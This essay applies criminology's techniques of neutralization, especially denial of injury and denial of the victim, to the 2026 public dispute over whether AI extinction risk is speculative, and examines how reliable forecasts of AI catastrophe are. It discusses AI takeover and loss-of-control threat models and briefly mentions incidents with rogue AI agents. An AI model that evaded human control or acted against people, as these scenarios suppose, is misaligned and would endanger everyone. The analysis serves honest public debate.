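# Denial of injury and denial of the victim in talk of catastrophic AI risk

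## What denial of injury and denial of the victim mean

In criminology, denial of injury and denial of the victim are two of the "techniques of neutralization" that the American sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza named in 1957. These techniques are justifications that let a person break a norm he accepts without seeing himself as a wrongdoer. In a denial of injury, he says that his conduct has not really hurt anyone. In a denial of the victim, he says that the victim deserved it, or he thinks of the victim as absent, unknown or abstract, if he thinks of a victim at all. Sykes and Matza were writing about teenage vandals and car thieves, but researchers have since applied the idea to tobacco managers, soldiers in combat and shoppers who pass over fair-trade products.

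Some people warn of catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI systems cause mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. Others now often reply that such a catastrophe is speculative or hypothetical, or that nothing of the kind has happened. This reply sounds much like "nobody got hurt", and it may also be a fair report of the evidence. Neither side usually takes enough care to tell a denial of injury from a fair report.

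### Why people break rules they believe in

In the 1950s, the leading school of thought on juvenile delinquency held that delinquents lived by their own moral code. The sociologist Albert Cohen described a delinquent subculture that opposed middle-class values point by point. If that were right, there would be little to explain, since a boy who steals because his friends' code prizes stealing is obeying his rules.

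Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, doubted that delinquents believe in a rival moral code. Many show guilt or shame on arrest, whereas someone who believed in such a code would be indignant. They often admire honest people. They also limit whom they will rob, which they would have no reason to do if they thought theft admirable. Some follow the rule "don't steal from friends", and one Jewish gang studied by the sociologist Frederic Thrasher left Jewish drunks alone. Delinquents also grow up dependent on adults who mostly condemn crime, including parents who commit crimes themselves. Sykes and Matza admitted that much of their evidence on guilt came from clinical cases and the impressions of people who dealt with young offenders, so this part of the argument is only suggestive. They then took up the philosopher Morris Cohen's question of why people "violate the laws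 in which they believe".

Sykes and Matza start from the observation that hardly anyone treats moral rules as absolute. Most people who think killing is wrong make an exception for the enemy in battle, and withdraw it once the enemy is a prisoner. Criminal law also makes exceptions, such as self-defence, necessity and insanity. On their account, the delinquent adds a few more that seem valid to him but that neither the courts nor society would accept. Sykes and Matza called this "an unrecognized extension of defenses to crimes". The delinquent still believes that stealing is wrong, but he doesn't think that what he did was quite stealing.

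Sykes and Matza also argued that such excuses often come before the act and make it possible. People usually call them rationalizations and assume that they come afterwards, to soothe a bad conscience. Researchers still debate whether neutralizations cause misconduct, as Ozer and Nti (2026) note in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, a study of the excuses that AI models produce.

The five techniques, with Sykes and Matza's slogans for them, are denial of responsibility ("I didn't mean it"), denial of injury ("I didn't really hurt anybody"), denial of the victim ("They had it coming to them"), condemnation of the condemners ("Everybody's picking on me") and appeal to higher loyalties ("I didn't do it for myself").

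### Denial of injury

For the delinquent, Sykes and Matza wrote, wrongfulness may turn on whether anyone "has clearly been hurt". Their examples are a mixed bag. The vandal calls his work mischief and adds that the owner can afford the repairs. The car thief says that he borrowed the car. Gang members describe their fight as a private quarrel between willing parties, and so nobody else's business. The vandal is admitting a loss and calling it small, the thief is changing the name of the act, and the gang members are pointing to consent. What the excuses have in common is that each loosens the tie between an act and its consequences. (Denial of responsibility works on a different tie, the one between the person and the act.)

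In Sykes and Matza's account, a delinquent boy feels "in a hazy fashion" that he has done no great harm, without reasoning his way to that conclusion. Respectable adults tend to laugh off pranks and truancy, so his excuse extends a way of thinking that everyone around him already shares.

The word "clearly" matters because a harm can be unclear for several reasons. It may never have occurred, it may be spread thinly over thousands of people, someone may have hidden it, or it may lie some years off. A person who admits wrongdoing only when the harm is obvious excuses himself in all of these cases, but he is right about the facts only when no harm occurred.

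### Victims who deserve it and victims nobody sees

A person who denies the victim admits both that he did the act and that it caused harm. In the better-known form, he casts himself as an avenger. He says the shopkeeper was a crook or the teacher was unfair, and so treats the theft or the broken windows as punishment. Sykes and Matza also cited assaults on homosexuals and on members of minorities who the attackers thought had got "out of place". They mentioned Robin Hood as a flattering version of the avenger.

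Sykes and Matza then described another form of denial of the victim, which summaries of the theory often leave out. This is partly their own fault, because their slogan, "They had it coming to them", fits only offenders who see themselves as avengers. In the other form, the victim is physically absent, unknown, or "a vague abstraction", as often happens in crimes against property, and nobody accuses the victim of anything. They suggested, without testing it, that norms and the thought of how other people will react can restrain someone only if they come to mind. A thief facing the victim is reminded of both, but a thief stealing from a chain store may not be.

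The absent victim is the relevant kind for AI catastrophe, since no one says that the people who would die deserve to. Nobody can name these people, and some of them do not exist yet. Sykes and Matza's description of the absent victim fits them, but it also fits anyone who might be harmed by anything in the future, including people downstream of a dam whose engineers took enormous care. A norm is easier to forget when the victim is hard to picture, which is a reason to watch for forgetting but does not show that any particular engineer has forgotten.

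This form is odd too, because it stretches the word "justification" to cover someone who never thought of the victim. The avenger has to tell himself a story about the shopkeeper, but when the victim is absent, the circumstances are enough, and the offender doesn't have to say or even think anything.

### A drunk driver who misses

Suppose a man drinks all evening and then drives home. His car passes a foot behind a woman who is reading her phone on a pedestrian crossing. Neither notices the other, and both go home and sleep well.

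Did he harm her? Harm is a setback to a person's interests, and the usual way to measure it is to ask whether she is worse off than she would otherwise have been. She isn't. She has no bruise and she never even had a fright. What he did do was impose a risk on her, which means that his conduct raised the probability that she would come to harm. Philosophers call her case one of pure risk, since the danger never turned into the harm and she never learned of it. (Some of them argue that being put in danger was itself a harm to her, and others deny it.)

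A wrong, by contrast, is a breach of a duty one person owes another, whether or not it leaves that person worse off. Most people would say the driver did wrong, and many would say he wronged her in particular.

"Injury" has two meanings. In ordinary speech, an injury is a hurt. In the stricter legal sense, according to *Damages § 2* in the American legal encyclopedia Am Jur 2d, injury is the illegal invasion of a legal right, and damage is the loss that results from it. The same entry notes that the two words are often used interchangeably. Johnson, in *Existence of an Injury*, explains that a negligence claim fails without some compensable harm, even if the defendant breached a duty. So the woman on the crossing could not win a negligence suit. But a landowner can sue a trespasser who walked across his field and caused no loss, because a trespass claim does not require loss.

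Sykes and Matza used "injury" in its everyday sense of harm. A denial of injury is therefore a denial of harm, and it leaves open whether the speaker put someone at risk or wronged them. If the driver hears about the woman the next morning and says "well, nobody got hurt", he is correct.

### Lies, mistakes and good excuses

He may also be neutralizing. If he believes that drunk driving is wrong, and the sentence lets him stop thinking about what he did, then it works as Sykes and Matza described, whether or not it is true. Several things look similar to neutralization but are distinct from it.

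If a drunk driver tells his wife that he had one beer, he is lying, because he knows the truth and wants her to believe something else. A neutralization has to convince the person who uses it, whether or not it convinces anyone else. If someone had spiked his lemonade and he thought he was sober, he would have made an honest mistake and had no guilt to deflect at the time. If his daughter was bleeding badly and no ambulance could come, he would have the defence of necessity, which courts recognize and most of his neighbours would too. If he thinks that drunk-driving laws are officious nonsense and that he drives better after a few pints, he rejects the norm. The theory doesn't cover him, because it explains only how people get round rules they accept.

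In arguments about AI, it is easy to forget that someone is denying injury in this sense only if he accepts the norm against endangering people and uses the denial to get round it. Someone who openly holds that faster progress justifies a small chance of mass death isn't denying injury. He either rejects the norm or ranks something above it, so the disagreement with him is moral. Someone who has looked at the arguments and sincerely puts the chance at zero isn't getting round the norm either, since he believes he is endangering nobody. He may be badly mistaken, in which case he needs evidence.

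Calling a statement a neutralization describes what it does for the speaker, not whether it is true. Sykes and Matza wrote that they were concerned with how denial of responsibility deflects blame, not with whether it is valid, and they said much the same about condemning the condemners. This also applies to denial of injury and denial of the victim. The vandal's victim may really be rich, and a person who answers "nobody has died" with "that's just a neutralization" has not yet said whether anybody has died. By Sykes and Matza's definition, the law and the wider society do not accept the justification, so the label does imply that the excuse fails as an excuse, though the facts in it may still be true. The driver's remark, for example, is accurate but does not excuse the driver.

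### Later additions to the theory

Sykes and Matza's list was a first attempt, and later researchers kept adding to it until the techniques overlapped badly. In *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*, Kaptein and van Helvoort (2019) tried to put them in order. They gathered 1,251 different examples from the literature and sorted them into 12 techniques with 60 subtechniques. They grouped the techniques under four headings: distorting the facts (saying that nobody has really proven that cigarettes cause lung cancer), negating the norm ("It's for the greater good"), blaming the circumstances ("I had no other choice"), and hiding behind oneself ("I'm just too lazy"). As a check, they asked a small panel of nine academics and practitioners to place 30 of the examples. The panel's placements matched their own 85% of the time for subtechniques and 93% for techniques.

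The headings are deliberately ordered so that the earlier an excuse appears, the more excuses remain if it fails. A person whose "nobody got hurt" turns out to be false can still say that it was for a good cause, and then that his boss insisted, while someone who begins with "I'm just like that" has no excuses left.

The scheme splits denial of the victim in two. It classes the claim that victims deserve it ("Suckers deserve to be taken advantage of") as negating the norm, and the denial of unseen victims as distorting the facts. Its example of the second is soldiers who can believe that they harmed no one because they never saw the faces or the bodies. Distorting the facts also includes asking for more evidence each time some arrives. Hiding behind oneself includes the "gravity disclaimer", a plea of imperfect knowledge in which the speaker admits that the bad outcome is possible but says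 that its probability is incalculable. This disclaimer is common in the debate over AI.

A heading like "distorting the facts" implies that the speaker is wrong, a judgment that Sykes and Matza avoided. The remark about cigarettes and lung cancer comes from a study of smokers published in 1974, and by then it was a distortion. In 1930, before the large studies of smoking and the disease, it would have been a reasonable summary of the evidence. So nobody can classify "it hasn't been proven" as a distortion without checking how strong the proof was when the speaker said it. With AI catastrophe, most of the effort of classifying a statement goes into that check.

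Postponement is a later addition from research on shoplifters. Ozer and Nti define it as putting off moral concern until later. A student who copies an essay and decides to feel bad about it after the exams is postponing. One of the thieves whom Kaptein and van Helvoort quote came close to describing it from the inside: "it seems wrong, but you can ignore that feeling sometimes". Postponement involves no claim about harm at all, and this sets it apart from denial of injury. The student may know perfectly well that she is cheating. (Some authors use "justification by postponement" for a promise to behave better in future, which is a different excuse.)

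The remaining tool is the sociologist Stanley Cohen's classification of denial. In *States of Denial*, Cohen (2001) asked what people do with unwelcome knowledge, especially of other people's suffering, and sorted denials by what the speaker denies. In literal denial, the speaker denies the fact itself, as when a mother insists that her husband cannot have touched their daughter and that the girl is making it up. In interpretive denial, the speaker accepts the fact but changes its meaning, as in "I am a social drinker, not an alcoholic". In implicatory denial, the speaker accepts the fact and its meaning but rejects what follows from them, as when a passenger watches a mugging on the underground and tells himself that someone else will deal with it.

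Denial of injury can be literal, as in "There isn't a scratch on the car", or interpretive, as in "I only borrowed it". A developer who agrees that AI might kill a great many people, and carries on as before without giving a reason, is not denying injury in either way and is much closer to the passenger on the underground.

Cohen wrote that some denials are simply true, that people make them in good faith, and that they can be "perfectly justified". Others are lies. He was most interested in those in between, where a person somehow knows and doesn't know. He also noted that calling "I didn't know" a denial, in the strict sense, assumes that the speaker did know. Cohen was writing about massacres and torture, which had happened and could be known about. A person who says that a catastrophe won't happen is making a forecast. He could be keeping from himself the evidence for the risk, or his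 own private sense of the odds, so an accusation of denial has to rest on what he has seen and what he believes. It helps to establish first exactly what he is asserting, because "speculative", "hypothetical" and "not yet realized" are three different claims.

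## What people assert when they call AI catastrophe speculative, hypothetical or not yet realized

A person who calls AI catastrophe speculative may mean that its probability is zero, low or unknown, that it would require machines nobody has built, or only that it has not happened yet. "Hypothetical" has much the same range. A listener learns very little from either word alone, because someone who means that the catastrophe has not happened yet may still be badly worried about it, while someone who thinks its probability is zero has no reason to worry.

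Most of the recent examples come from one dispute. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and had previously worked at OpenAI, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Fortune (2026) reported that his colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were more concerned. Executives, politicians and other researchers soon responded.

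### From "zero" to "very unlikely"

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips train many of the most powerful AI models, gave the flattest answer. "There is 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world," he told CBS News, speaking of 2030. Financial Express reports that he also called the warnings "doomsday narratives" and thought it irresponsible to scare people. Coxon had written "could", so only a probability of zero would contradict him. Huang gave that figure for 2030, while Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, and a person could consistently put the chance of extinction at zero by 2030 and at one in ten by 2036. Huang plainly meant more than that, since he also said, in remarks that BOL News carried, that predictions of human extinction from AI are "not grounded in science". But a forecast can lack scientific grounds without having a probability of zero.

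Donald Trump called the danger a "hoax" on 14 September, BOL News reports, in a phone call with Huang, who was speaking at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Calling a danger a hoax means accusing somebody of inventing it, and is naturally taken to mean that there is no risk. Trump's other remarks fit badly with that reading. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, which suggests that it needs one, and his Treasury secretary was soon discussing an AI safety notification mechanism with China. The investor Steve Eisman made a more specific accusation. Asianet Newsable quotes him saying that AI companies have no moats around their business and are "trying to manufacture a crisis" that will bring in regulation. He may be right about the motive, but people can profit from warning of a real danger, as sellers of smoke alarms do.

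Andrew Ng, who helped launch the Google Brain research group, told Bloomberg TV in the same weeks that fears of extinction were "much more science fiction than science". In the same interview he accepted that AI brings real risks, including cybersecurity risks, and asked the industry to work on better testing and on "practical engineering problems". His claim is mostly about where effort should go. He gave no number, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would contradict Huang's zero but not Ng's claim.

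Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, clearly means that the probability is low. In *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, he told the podcaster Liron Shapira that people would have to be "incredible idiots" to let technology run amok until it decided to do away with them. "I can't say it cannot happen," he said, but he called it very unlikely. The programme notes record that he also signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. The two positions are consistent because his low estimate depends on people not behaving like idiots, so it gives them no reason to drop precautions.

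### Nobody knows

Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at RAND, an American research institute, says that forecasts of extinction are "better understood as prophecies". He argues that each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. He and his RAND colleagues had examined three routes (nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering of the climate) and wrote that extinction "cannot be ruled out", though an actor who tried it would face significant constraints. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), the column that reports his view, gives a plain "No" as its short answer. It is easy to slip from "nobody can know" to "it won't happen", and the column does so within a few paragraphs. If the forecasts really are untestable, that counts against a confident no about as much as against a confident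 10%.

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks forecasts of AI catastrophe differ so wildly because "we are clueless". In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), she says the lower forecasts are probably nearer the truth. She still criticizes the people who increase the risk, comparing them to bankers in the 2008 crisis and observing that those who carry most of the risk "are not the ones making the decisions".

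Some people inside the industry share the complaint about evidence. The BBC spoke to people who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, and some responded to the warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". According to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an Albanian account of the BBC's story, they argued that claims of extinction often rest on very hypothetical scenarios with no concrete proof. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the new alarm was exaggerated because it lacked detail. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there is no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that end in human deaths. Hubinger, who puts the chance of disaster at a little over 10%, does not think it inevitable either and could agree with Fraser.

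Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind before founding a company for AI safety research, explained the laughter differently. He said people have talked about this for years and nobody at an AI company discovered it last week. A researcher who laughs for that reason is not denying anything. Jain himself named concrete dangers he wants the industry to prevent, such as users and hackers getting round a model's safety restrictions.

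"Speculative" can also indicate how much confidence to place in a claim, without settling what to do about it. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini starts with harms that are definitely happening, such as students who rely on chatbots and so don't learn, and moves on to others that he admits are "slightly more speculative". He still considers these more likely than doom and "exceptionally bad".

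### Machines that do not exist, disasters that have not happened

In *Andy the NPC is clueless about AI* (spiked, December 2026), the journalist Andrew Orlowski mocked the British prime minister for wanting to save the world from "a killer AI that doesn't exist". This is hard to dispute as a description of the present, and people who take AI risk seriously concede a version of it. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, likened denial of AI risk to denial of climate change. But he thought it reasonable to call doubts about superintelligent systems scepticism rather than denial, because such systems do not exist and nobody can test them for safety.

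The fact that superintelligence doesn't exist yet may give a newspaper reader a good reason to think about something else. It is a weaker excuse for a company that is trying to build superintelligence, because the company plans to change that. If people object to how the company is doing the work now, it can't answer them by pointing out that the work isn't finished.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the AI companies, relied partly on the same fact in an essay of 10 September, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). The essay addresses Cooper, a television presenter who had interviewed Coxon, and calls some of what Coxon said true and some of it speculative. Marcus mainly argues that even if machines wanted to take over, were superintelligent and could not simply be unplugged, someone would still have to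 explain how motive and superintelligence would lead to the death of every human being. He doubts that machines want to take over now or will any time soon, and he says their superintelligence is "also not true yet, though presumably true eventually". He has never seen anyone explain this step with any sophistication, and he found the best attempt he knows, a popular 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, weak on this point.

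The missing step is one towards extinction, and Vermeer's study and Ng's remark are also about extinction. Marcus said on Fox Business on 5 October that AI will lead to loss of human life (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). A disaster that killed millions would also be a catastrophe, and it would take far fewer steps than one that left no survivors, even on islands and submarines. The sceptics have mostly attacked the most extreme forecast, extinction, partly because Coxon and Hubinger made it, and they could win that argument without showing that lesser disasters are unlikely.

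"It has not happened yet" is the most modest of the five claims. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, the freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) lists years of alarms from technology executives about lost jobs, unimaginable risks and loss of control, and adds, "None of that has come to pass." For extinction, that would be true as long as anyone was alive to say it. Jones makes a better point about the forecasters. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years, and Elon Musk said fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars within ten. Such failures are a fair reason to discount the same people's next predictions, but they don't help in judging anyone else's. Others dispute how much has already gone wrong. In October, Lehmann (2026) asked Kaplan in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* what the summer's incidents with rogue AI agents did and did not show.

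### The same words in 2023 and 2024

In May 2023 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and many other executives and researchers signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". Marcus did not sign it, though he had signed an open letter that March asking for a pause in AI development. He thought the threat was "overblown", according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), but in Terra Daily's text of the same interview he also asked for "serious regulation". The same year Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* contrasted "existing dangers" such as wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography with an "imagined potential to wipe out humanity".

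Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) proposed inferring each camp's motives from its language, since one talks about safety, another about ethics and a third about economics. This works less well with "speculative" and "hypothetical", which both the industry's critics and its suppliers use.

In 2024 California's legislature considered Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against mass casualties and disasters of similar size. Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, objected to the bill's priorities, saying it leaned towards hypothetical existential risks and neglected harms that people could already demonstrate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but he agreed with its author in his veto message that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

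### Developers who say the danger is real

Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, do not call the catastrophe speculative. Altman wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world", as The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday* reports. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes him as saying, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". In a leaked prospectus for its sale of shares, Anthropic warns investors of "existential risks to humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times column. In 2023 Marcus asked people who talk like this, "why are you working on this at all?" By September 2026, lawmakers, investors and millions of other people were asking much the same question, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*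 (2026).

Altman justifies building AI by saying that others would build it with less care. OpenAI is "not going to be the only creator of this technology", he told ABC News in 2023 (quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*), and others will leave out safety limits that OpenAI puts in. This argument assumes that superintelligence will arrive whoever abstains, that it will be safer if a careful developer leads than if a careless one does, and that a developer who stops gives up its influence over the result. Someone who believes all this can consistently think the risk terrible and keep building. But each careful newcomer also adds a competitor to the race that makes the others feel they cannot stop. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman) recounts that Anthropic began when OpenAI employees worried about safety left to start their own company.

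To a critic, continuing to build AI despite the risk may look like Cohen's implicatory denial. Yampolskiy describes a similar "implicit" denial among AI researchers who accept the science but fail to act on it. Amodei and Altman, though, have done more than Cohen's passenger on the underground. In an essay published on 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei called for slower improvement of AI models, stronger testing, independent evaluation, and coordination among companies and between countries. Altman endorsed the essay and promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. According to the Straits Times, he told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. The newspaper also reports that the companies see two obstacles, the antitrust trouble they fear if they agree on a pause among themselves and the competitive models produced by Chinese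 start-ups.

Critics point to what the companies have not done. Anthropic has said it will bring in evaluators from Faculty, an AI company owned by Accenture, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would tell the BBC when outside evaluators would start. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports that Anthropic refused to let Britain's AI Security Institute test one of its newest models before release. It also complains that companies which ask governments to take responsibility are pressing for a vast expansion of data centres. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to sell shares to the public within a year. Marcus thinks many insiders have "come up with justifications" for continuing to work on a technology they consider dangerous.

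The appeal to worse rivals is a reasoned position, but it is also a very old excuse, and in Kaptein and van Helvoort's scheme it would sit close to "I had no other choice". One way to tell the two apart is to look at conduct that rivals do not constrain. Competition from China may explain why a company keeps training larger models, but it explains much less well why a company would keep a government institute from testing one before release, unless a few weeks' delay would be ruinous. So the charge of implicatory denial does not fit Amodei and Altman's position as a whole, which they have argued for and partly acted on. The charge has more force where a company makes a promise without a date or fails to take an easy precaution.

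Someone can join an AI developer without taking its side. Paul Christiano, who formerly headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that AI could bring an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports this along with OpenAI's announcement that he was joining the board of its nonprofit foundation. If he hopes to make the company safer from there, whether his choice makes sense depends on how much influence the board has, and calling it denial would overlook that.

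### From "speculative" to "no wrong"

None of the sceptical statements shows by itself that it is all right to build these systems. To reach that conclusion takes an argument with several more steps:

1. The catastrophe is speculative.
2. Nobody has suffered an injury yet.
3. Conduct is wrong only if it injures someone.
4. An injury needs an identifiable victim.
5. An injury needs an author to whom others can trace it.
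6. So building these systems is no wrong.

This argument is a reconstruction. None of the people quoted above asserts all of it, and the premises about what makes conduct wrong, who can be a victim and who counts as an author usually go unstated. It would be unfair to attribute those premises to anyone whose conclusion does not need them.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that conduct is wrong only if it injures someone. If that claim is false, the drunk driver who missed the woman on the crossing still did wrong, and a developer who gambles with other people's lives may have done wrong too. Even if the claim is true, the absence of injuries so far shows only that building AI has not been wrong so far. The case that it won't be wrong in the future rests on the word "speculative", and some of the word's five meanings support that case better than others.

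If the probability is zero, nobody is in danger and the rest of the argument is unnecessary. If it is low, the argument needs the further premise that people may impose a small chance of mass death on others without asking them. If it is unknown, the argument needs a rule that an unproven risk counts as no risk. The claim that the machines do not exist stops being true once a developer builds them, and the fact that a catastrophe has not happened yet does not show whether it will. The premises about victims and responsibility are a fallback. If the disaster came, the dead would be people whom no developer could have named in advance, and many companies would have contributed to it. The argument is most persuasive when a listener accepts "speculative" in the sense of "not yet" and then draws the conclusion as if it meant "zero probability".

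Taken literally, Huang's and Trump's statements depend only on the first step. Ng's argument does not depend on the conclusion, since he is recommending a different kind of safety work. Vardi's "very unlikely" would excuse someone only if it were combined with a view about acceptable risk, and he signed a warning instead. Amodei and Altman reject the first step and base their case for building on what their rivals would do.

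Several sceptics grant that extinction is speculative but do not accept that this makes AI companies blameless. Marcus thinks AI is already harming people. Jones, who writes for a campaign against AI called Pull the Plug, complains that talk of extinction may hide everyday harms such as copyright theft. Véliz objects to the gamble itself, which makes sense only if conduct can be wrong before anyone is hurt. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, regards the destruction of humanity as a story that the AI industry has imposed, and wants people to challenge it. Paris Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, compares the "theoretical" threat to the plot of a science fiction film. He is hostile to the companies and, as his title implies, thinks the story makes them money.

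### Three tests for a neutralization

A statement about AI risk meets Sykes and Matza's definition of a neutralization if the speaker accepts the norm against endangering people and the statement licenses the speaker's own conduct. A columnist who calls superintelligence a fantasy has no conduct of his own to excuse, however others use his column. A financial interest is a reason to look harder at whether a statement licenses the speaker's conduct. Yampolskiy recalls the tobacco representatives who assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and he counts stock options and career prospects among the reasons AI developers may not see danger in their own products. But an interest does not make a belief insincere, and Eisman and Marx both suspect that the people who issue the warnings have interests of their own.

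A further test is whether the speaker holds promised benefits to a looser standard than feared harms. In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, wrote that with AI people could take on challenges "from curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel". He called developing it a moral obligation, "far from a risk that we should fear". Elsewhere in the essay he faulted people who fear extinction for having no testable hypothesis, although interstellar travel is also unrealized. Someone who applied the same standard to both predictions would doubt both or believe both. When a person doubts only the predictions that would get in his way, his scepticism probably serves his interests. Altman does better on this test. He has promised that AI will "fix" the climate crisis and bring extreme wealth to everybody, as Jones notes with some scorn, but he has forecast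 disaster just as freely.

Huang appears to accept the norm, since he says that companies can move quickly while pausing when their systems are not safe. He gives a commercial reason, telling CBS that Nvidia's success is "directly connected to the safe deployment of products and services" and that its value would fall otherwise, but he may have other reasons too. His statement also gives him a justification for selling chips and rejecting a coordinated slowdown, because if the chance of disaster is zero there is nothing to slow down for. It is harder to tell whether he applies the same standard of proof to dangers and benefits, because the interview covered only dangers. He does call the warnings unscientific, but he gives no more scientific support for his own estimate of exactly zero.

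When reporters asked France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, about the warnings, he said that definitive statements can become "a way to escape collective responsibility". He was referring to predictions of doom, but the remark applies equally to a definitive claim that the risk is zero. Huang's sentence can therefore serve as a neutralization. It does so for him only if it quiets private doubts, and outsiders can't see whether he has any. If he has none, he is stating a firm belief, which may be true.

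Marcus also accepts the norm, and more vocally. He wants regulation, and he told Fox Business that leaving the industry to police itself is not enough. He doesn't build these systems, so his doubts about extinction license no conduct of his own, and he uses those doubts to criticize the people who build them. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that people who loudly claimed human-level AI was near wanted to slow the technology down but ended up speeding it up. He is also about as cautious about predicted benefits as he is about predicted catastrophe. In 2023 he allowed "a chance" that AI not yet invented would help with science, medicine and the care of the old. By these tests, his "speculative" is an ordinary judgment about evidence. If a chip salesman put the title of Marcus's essay on a slide to reassure a nervous customer, the same words would license the sale,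 and we would have to apply the tests to the salesman.

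## How much evidence a claim of future catastrophe needs

Nobody has calculated the chance of an AI catastrophe the way an insurer calculates the chance of a car crash, and there are good reasons to think nobody can at present. In at least that sense, it is true that the risk is speculative, which is the premise of the argument that no wrong is being done. But the premise doesn't show that the chance is small, or that anyone may stop looking into it.

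### Why the numbers have so little behind them

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest case for treating these probabilities as guesses. In their 2024 Normal Tech essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they find only three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic that a probability is right.

One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and although the estimate depends on which drivers count as similar, it might vary by only 20% or so, which is accurate enough to set premiums. There are no past cases of extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these helps much in predicting whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of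 it.

Another way is to work from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid destroying civilization without having seen it happen, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts, know how much rarer larger ones are, and can estimate how large a catastrophic one would have to be. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that a machine needs about as many computations as a human brain to match its abilities, and then to guess how many a brain performs. Even if both guesses were right, they would not be evidence about loss of control.

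The last way is to ask for trust based on a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor think this fails too, because a forecaster can have an excellent record on elections and wars and still greatly exaggerate rare disasters without anyone being able to tell. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one never gives a probability below 1%. She would put a one-in-a-million event at 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. Yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts before the other forecaster was 95% sure to be ahead on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score. Both are common ways of scoring forecasts.

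Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of the errors are overestimates. People go into AI research partly because they believe AI will change the world, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high. When Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in Normal Tech in October 2026, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they wrote that current estimates were "no more rigorous" than those of 2024. They don't accuse the forecasters of trying to mislead, and they think putting numbers on forecasts is generally a good habit.

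Estimates of extinction also depend on chains of assumptions. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction requires five things: someone builds superintelligence, its goals conflict with ours, its makers don't notice in time, nobody can stop it, and it goes on to kill everyone. A person who gives each step an 80% chance, granted the steps before it, arrives at 33%. Someone who gives each step 50% arrives at 3%, and someone who gives each 30% arrives at about 0.2%. None of these people sounds unreasonable about any single step, but the highest answer is more than 130 times the lowest. (The true figure could also be higher than a chain suggests, because there may be routes to the same disaster that the chain leaves out.)

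In "p(Doom) Is Stupid", a November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal, two writers call for much closer inspection of such steps. The title uses the common slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. They say they have no special knowledge of AI, but they have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental apocalypse and are used to finding that new dangers look a lot like old ones. They question the RAND study of extinction, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads, but left open extinction by powerful greenhouse gases that an AI manufactured in secret. They ask why an AI that could secretly commandeer that much industry couldn't also make more warheads.

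It's a good question, although it could just as well mean that RAND was too relaxed about warheads. The writers also say that extinction is the wrong standard, and they consider many routes to lesser catastrophes speculative too. But they accept that AI creates real risks, mainly through misuse by governments and criminals, and that its makers have to account for them.

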